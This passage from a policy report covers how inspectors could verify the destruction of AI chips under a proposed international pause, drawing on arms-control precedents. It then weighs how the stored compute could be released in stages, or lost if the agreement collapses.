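3. They seal the racks and keep cameras on them until technicians remove the chips.
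4. Technicians drill through each logic die in front of an inspector, who records its serial number.
5. Sealed containers carry the remains to the disintegrator. Inspectors weigh each container before and after the journey, watch the machine and examine a sample of the residue.
6. The technical body issues a certificate with the serial numbers, method, place, date and witnesses, and takes the chips off the register.

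A matching serial number is weak evidence that a chip is genuine, since anyone can engrave a number on a dummy. A secret key stored inside the chip can also be used to identify it. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracted this key could fake the chip's location, and an extracted key could also make a dummy look genuine.

A speed test is harder to cheat. Inspectors could have each chip multiply two 100,000-by-100,000 tables of random numbers. This takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, so an undamaged H100 would finish in roughly three seconds at 16-bit precision, while an A100 would take more than six. Inspectors would choose the numbers on the spot, so nobody could compute the answer in advance.

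Broken chips are the weak point because they cannot run the test. A dishonest owner could label 500 dummies as broken H100s and keep the 500 real ones. Inspectors would therefore have to X-ray or open every chip that failed, and question any site that reported far more failures than others with hardware of the same age.

Inspectors also have to catch any substitution before the chips reach the disintegrator. The NSA tells its staff to destroy devices in bulk where possible and mix the debris, which protects secrets but makes it impossible to tell which chip a grain came from. Weighing the residue would not help much, since the logic dies of 10,000 H100s contain only about 15 kilograms of silicon.

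#### How many chips to test

By the formula used for re-running declared work, 300 random tests give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake if 1 percent of the chips are fake. This is a decent test for a batch of 10,000 chips, because an owner who held back 100 or more real ones would probably be caught. For a million chips, 1 percent is 10,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four months at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. Inspectors therefore need larger samples for larger batches if they want to limit the number of chips that escape. The training times in the table use the same assumptions about precision and utilization.

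| Fakes among 1,000,000 chips | Time the hidden chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP | Random tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 300 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3,000 |
| 100 | 117 days | 30,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | 170,000 |

The speed test is so short that inspectors could run it on every chip still in a working server. They would then need random samples only for slower checks, such as opening the package. If they find a single fake, they should examine the whole batch, because the host would probably call one fake a clerical error.

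All of this applies only to chips that a government presents. If a chip was never on the register, verifiers will not notice that it is missing when the others are destroyed.

### What arms inspectors have learned

#### Missiles and bombers

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The deadline for the longer-range missiles was June 1, 1991. Five types of on-site inspection helped each side check the other.

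The INF Treaty specified how to destroy each type of missile. It required the American Pershing II to be burned or destroyed with explosives, according to a copy of the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, describes how other missiles were cut in half. Both countries could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems. A chip agreement that let owners keep the memory stacks would make a similar concession.

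According to We Are The Mighty's *How America literally chops the heads off of nuclear bombers*, the START I treaty required severing a bomber's tail at a place "obviously not an assembly joint", so that mechanics could not bolt it back on. For the same reason, technicians should drill through a chip's logic die and not just cut its connector or circuit board, which a repair shop could replace.

From August 1993, the US Air Force cut up 365 B-52 bombers in Arizona to comply with the treaty. Workers first removed the usable parts. A crane then dropped a 13,000-pound steel blade on each plane four times, cutting it into five pieces, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*. The pieces stayed outside for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them. Davis-Monthan Air Force Base's *The final elimination of a B-52G* (2013) notes that the later New START treaty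 allowed 60 days.

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its members eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. They burned or neutralized the chemicals in special plants, with international inspectors present while the plants were running. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

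Much of the American delay came from the danger of the work. People living near the depots opposed incinerators, and engineers had to develop and build other kinds of plants. Shredding chips produces dust and toxic metals, but it is far safer than opening old shells full of nerve agent, so there is little technical reason for such a long delay. Owners do have a commercial reason to delay, because they can keep earning money from chips that are waiting to be destroyed. An agreement could remove that reason by requiring technicians to drill the chips at the start, even if the disintegrators took years to shred them all.

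Syria is the more worrying precedent. It joined the convention in 2013, and other countries helped destroy its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. But the declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

#### Warheads that inspectors may not see

Nuclear warheads are difficult to authenticate because their designs are secret. In an American field test in 1967, inspectors tried to tell real warheads from fakes as workers dismantled them. More access helped the inspectors find the fakes but also exposed classified information.

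Britain and Norway tried another approach in a 2009 exercise, using radioactive cobalt in place of the material in a warhead. The inspectors' detector had an "information barrier", which hid the measurements and showed only whether the object had passed. Seals and cameras helped the inspectors follow the object through dismantlement. But when they first saw an object the host called a warhead, they had no independent proof that it was one.

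Chips are much easier in this respect, since inspectors can run them. The owner's secrets are also fairly easy to protect. A chip's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, and the NSA considers this kind of memory erased after an hour without power. The owner can remove and shred the storage drives separately, so inspectors would be unlikely to get a copy of the model. If the owner designed the chip, its layout is harder to hide from someone holding it, so the owner might insist on keeping or melting the residue.

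#### Why chips need closer supervision than missiles

The logic dies of 16 million H100s would weigh about 24 tonnes, less than one Soviet SS-20 missile. Satellite images could not confirm that a country had destroyed them, and a worker could carry a die out in a pocket. There would also be about 6,000 times as many chips to destroy as there were missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty.

Inspectors therefore have to be present when the chips are destroyed and keep an unbroken record of where each chip has been, which is much easier once the chips are in a few large data centers.

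### How long would destruction last?

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The old missiles were gone, but the Navy still had similar ship-launched ones, and engineers had adapted one for use on land.

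The people who design and make AI chips would also keep their knowledge after the chips were destroyed. How quickly a country could replace its chips would depend mainly on whether the factories were running, idle or destroyed. Factories running at their 2025 rate could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents in about three days. If the factories were idle but intact, the first new chips might take about four months, since an advanced chip spends roughly three months in production and several more weeks in packaging and testing. Rebuilding destroyed factories might take a decade or more.

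In that case, destroying every chip would increase the breakout time for a 10^26 FLOP training run from 57 days (the earlier estimate for a million chips) to about 200 days. This assumes the violator waits four months and then trains on 100,000 new chips. Destroying chips that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would therefore gain less than five months, which is a modest benefit.

The case for destroying chips is much stronger if the factories are gone too, because a country could not easily replace them in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic dies. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

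Because of that concentration, countries would also recover at different speeds. If the factories in Taiwan were idle but intact, whoever controlled them could replace its chips first. China could also start again with its own, smaller chip industry. Both governments would therefore want to settle what happens to the factories before destroying many chips. Otherwise, the destruction could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

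The delay would also shrink as algorithms improved, because a violator would need fewer or weaker chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to become feasible eventually for this reason. They think such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than a hidden data center capable of the forbidden training.

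## Letting the stock back into use when a pause ends

If governments ended a pause by lifting every limit and releasing the chips on the same day, the largest legal training run could grow a thousandfold within about a month. Under the MIRI draft, the largest legal run during the pause would have been 10^24 FLOP. A million H100-equivalents, a sixteenth of the chips running at the end of 2025, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

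Better training methods would add to the jump. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year of a three-year pause, the increase in effective compute would be:

*1,000 × 3^3 = 27,000*

The draft's whitelist of approved techniques would keep new methods out of legal training runs, so developers would get the new methods and the chips together when the pause ends. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that the computation used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A 27,000-fold jump would then amount to about four years of ordinary progress in a few weeks. If a research ban held efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, the jump would be about 1,700-fold, nearly all of it from the chips.

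### Raising the limit in steps

Governments could instead raise the limit on training runs a little at a time. The length of the release depends on the size of the gap and the growth they allow each year:

*years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

At threefold growth a year, closing the thousandfold physical gap takes 6.3 years. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a managed slowdown, offers a comparison, although its growth limits apply to new production. According to *plan a by ai 2040*, countries would cap their output of robots and computing power at fourfold growth a year, which would close the gap in five years. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, which would take ten years.

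The 6.3-year schedule counts only physical operations. If governments held effective compute to threefold growth a year, closing the 27,000-fold gap would take 9.3 years. They would have to ration the stored methods as well as the chips, and methods are harder to release evenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training 7.2-fold. Approving one such technique would use up 1.8 years of allowed growth at once.

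Even the 9.3-year figure holds only if nobody discovers anything new during the release. If algorithms kept improving 1.2-fold a year, the release would take 11 years, and at twofold it would take 25. At threefold, new methods would use up all the permitted growth in effective compute, so the limit on physical operations could never rise. A government that promised to hold effective compute to a fixed growth rate would therefore have to keep restricting research long after the pause had formally ended.

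Part of the gap, though, covers capabilities that developers had already reached before the pause. With methods 27 times as efficient, a run of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP would match the pre-pause Grok 4 run. On the 6.3-year schedule, developers would take the first 2.7 years to reach that point. Governments could reasonably shorten this period if they considered the old models safe, and keep the slower pace for the remaining 3.6 years, when each step would produce something new. Scher and colleagues would probably object, since they deliberately set the draft's limit well below the 2025 frontier.

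### Operations, chips or links

A limit on operations is the easiest to adjust, because the parties only have to change a number, but it is also the easiest to overrun. A million chips that are on and connected can reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes, and nothing physical stops them from continuing to 10^27.

Unsealing only some of the chips physically limits the speed of a run, but not its size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares limits on operations with limits on hardware and points out that researchers could run their hardware for longer. The number of chips released also has to be very small to hold anyone to the schedule. The table shows how many H100s, linked together, would need a full year to reach each limit.

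| Years since release began | Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Linked H100s that reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 80 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 720 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 6,500 |
| 6 | 7 × 10^26 | 58,000 |
| 6.3 | 10^27 | 80,000 |

Releasing a thousandth of the 2025 stock, or 16,000 chips, as a single cluster would be far too much at the start. The cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in two days and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in six months.

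Restoring the links between chips in stages fits the schedule better. Most of the stock could serve customers in the slow-link groups described earlier, and regulators would let the groups grow from 80 chips to 80,000. A group of 720 chips would need nine years to do a training run that the schedule allows two years later. This approach is again vulnerable to training that needs little communication between groups.

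How hard a limit is to break depends mostly on who holds the missing parts. By the earlier estimates, seals on chips at home would delay a breach by only days, which is little better than a limit on operations. Keeping the fast switches abroad would delay it by weeks, and keeping the chips abroad would delay it by months. It is probably best to restore links gradually, keep the unused switches abroad, and set a legal limit on operations that inspectors check.

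Each of these steps is easier to take than to reverse. Owners who have started earning money from released chips will resist sealing them again. Lowering the limit again also does nothing about a dangerous model already trained under the higher one, and Barnett argues that containing such a model would cost far more than never training it. Each increase should therefore need fresh approval, so that the limit stays where it is if there is disagreement.

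### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

Critics of the draft, including supporters of Plan A, say that it does not. They also argue that a pause of several decades followed by a very fast takeoff (a steep rise in AI abilities) would be worse than slower, continuous development. Under Plan A, developers would keep building more capable models while they could still control them, and use those models for safety research. A long halt at a low level of AI capability would give researchers time but no advanced models to study.

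The draft's defenders answer that a body able to halt training can also control how fast it resumes. If a gradual return is safer, the parties can choose one when the pause ends. They think writing the details now would be false precision, because the people making the decision will know much more about AI safety.

The draft does include a process for this. Its technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to recommend changes to the thresholds. The body could change technical definitions itself, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, while changes to the agreement's purposes or structure would need the council's consensus. All members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working. That interval is too long for a staged release, because a limit that triples every year would rise 27-fold between meetings.

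The draft has no schedule or test for moving from one step to the next. Its conditions for lifting restrictions include a consensus that alignment methods work and strong controls on misuse, but it does not say who would judge whether these are met, or how. The last stage of its timetable, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", is a single sentence saying that the world implements the solutions it has found, which the critics rightly say is not much of a plan.

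Plan A has a similar gap. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how the United States and China could destroy each other's data centers but giving no procedure for deciding which uses of computing power to allow. At one point in the scenario, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even improvising case by case would improve on the status quo.

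#### Is a fast return more dangerous?

The dispute is partly about whether rapid progress is more dangerous than the same progress made slowly. Gan separates two kinds of danger. One builds up for as long as a model of a given ability is in use, and the other comes from each advance to a stronger model. Slower progress means more months of exposure to the first kind. If the second depends only on how far developers advance, faster progress does no extra harm.

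Gan models a lab that stops for 12 months, learns nothing useful about safety, and then catches up quickly because it has more computing power than before. The pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent, because the lab spends less time at each later capability level. In the same model, a pause that starts after month 13 of an 18-month takeoff raises the risk, because the lab spends the extra year with a more dangerous model.

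Gan warns that the result could reverse if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. Such a rise seems likely, because testing a model, finding a fault and agreeing on a response all take time that extra chips cannot fully replace. The percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements.

Gan also models a controlled return. The lab first spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then develops new models at the pace it would have kept without the pause. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent if safety research is about 70 percent as productive as Gan assumes in the central case. This supports the defenders' view that a pause need not end in a rush to develop new models. But Gan assumes that a regulator can enforce the pace throughout.

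### What a country must do before it leaves

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, wording that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During its 12 months' notice, it must hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment as well as its clusters. It must also help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Leaving would not protect it from sabotage or force if the other members had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence.

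Under these duties, the United States would have to give up about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, based on 2025 figures. Destroying that many H100s within the year would take about 45 crews working every day at the pace of Oak Ridge's hard-drive disposal.

A country with a million chips and a tested training recipe could complete a frontier run in about two months, so it could finish several before its notice expired. The order in which the country gives up its equipment therefore matters more than the deadline. A better clause would require it to hand over the fast network parts in the first few days and move or destroy the chips afterwards.

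The clause also depends on somebody remaining to enforce it. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. If both gave notice of withdrawal, each would owe its chips to a council that both were leaving.

### If nobody is left to control the return

The defenders' answer fails in that case, because a collapse removes the body that would slow the chips' return. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of the plan, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, a three-year pause followed by a 6.3-year release would have a 48 percent chance of failing before the release was complete. An agreement would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years intact.

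This is the best argument for starting the release early. After three years of threefold increases, the remaining physical gap is 37-fold, so a collapse then would be much less of a shock than one on the last day of a strict pause. But an early release also brings dangerous models closer while safety research is less advanced. The same author still thinks a simple slowdown enforced by strict limits on computing power is probably better than none. The author's guesses for the chance of a great future are 50 percent with such a slowdown, 20 percent without one, and 95 percent with a well-run Plan A.

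Plan A would store up far more computing power than a pause that halted chip production. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would happen about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. On that estimate, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

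A fixed stock avoids that growth, though stored algorithms would still speed up development. By the same rule, retiring 90 percent of the chips would stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to about five years. The same cut adds only 26 days to training a model with a tested recipe, because an intelligence explosion consists mostly of new research and such training does not. The rule is a rough estimate, but it suggests that retirement matters most when nobody is left to control the release.

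The parties could also agree in advance on a reserve that each would keep if the deal broke down, which Plan A calls "cold storage". The reserves would be small and roughly reflect the balance of power before the deal. Data centers outside the reserves would be located within easy reach of the rival country, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that either country could quickly destroy the other's chips.

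Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy each other's data centers. If the United States broke the deal, China could either race with its data centers intact or destroy the American ones and lose its own in return. By 2040 China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States under Plan A, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave China further behind.
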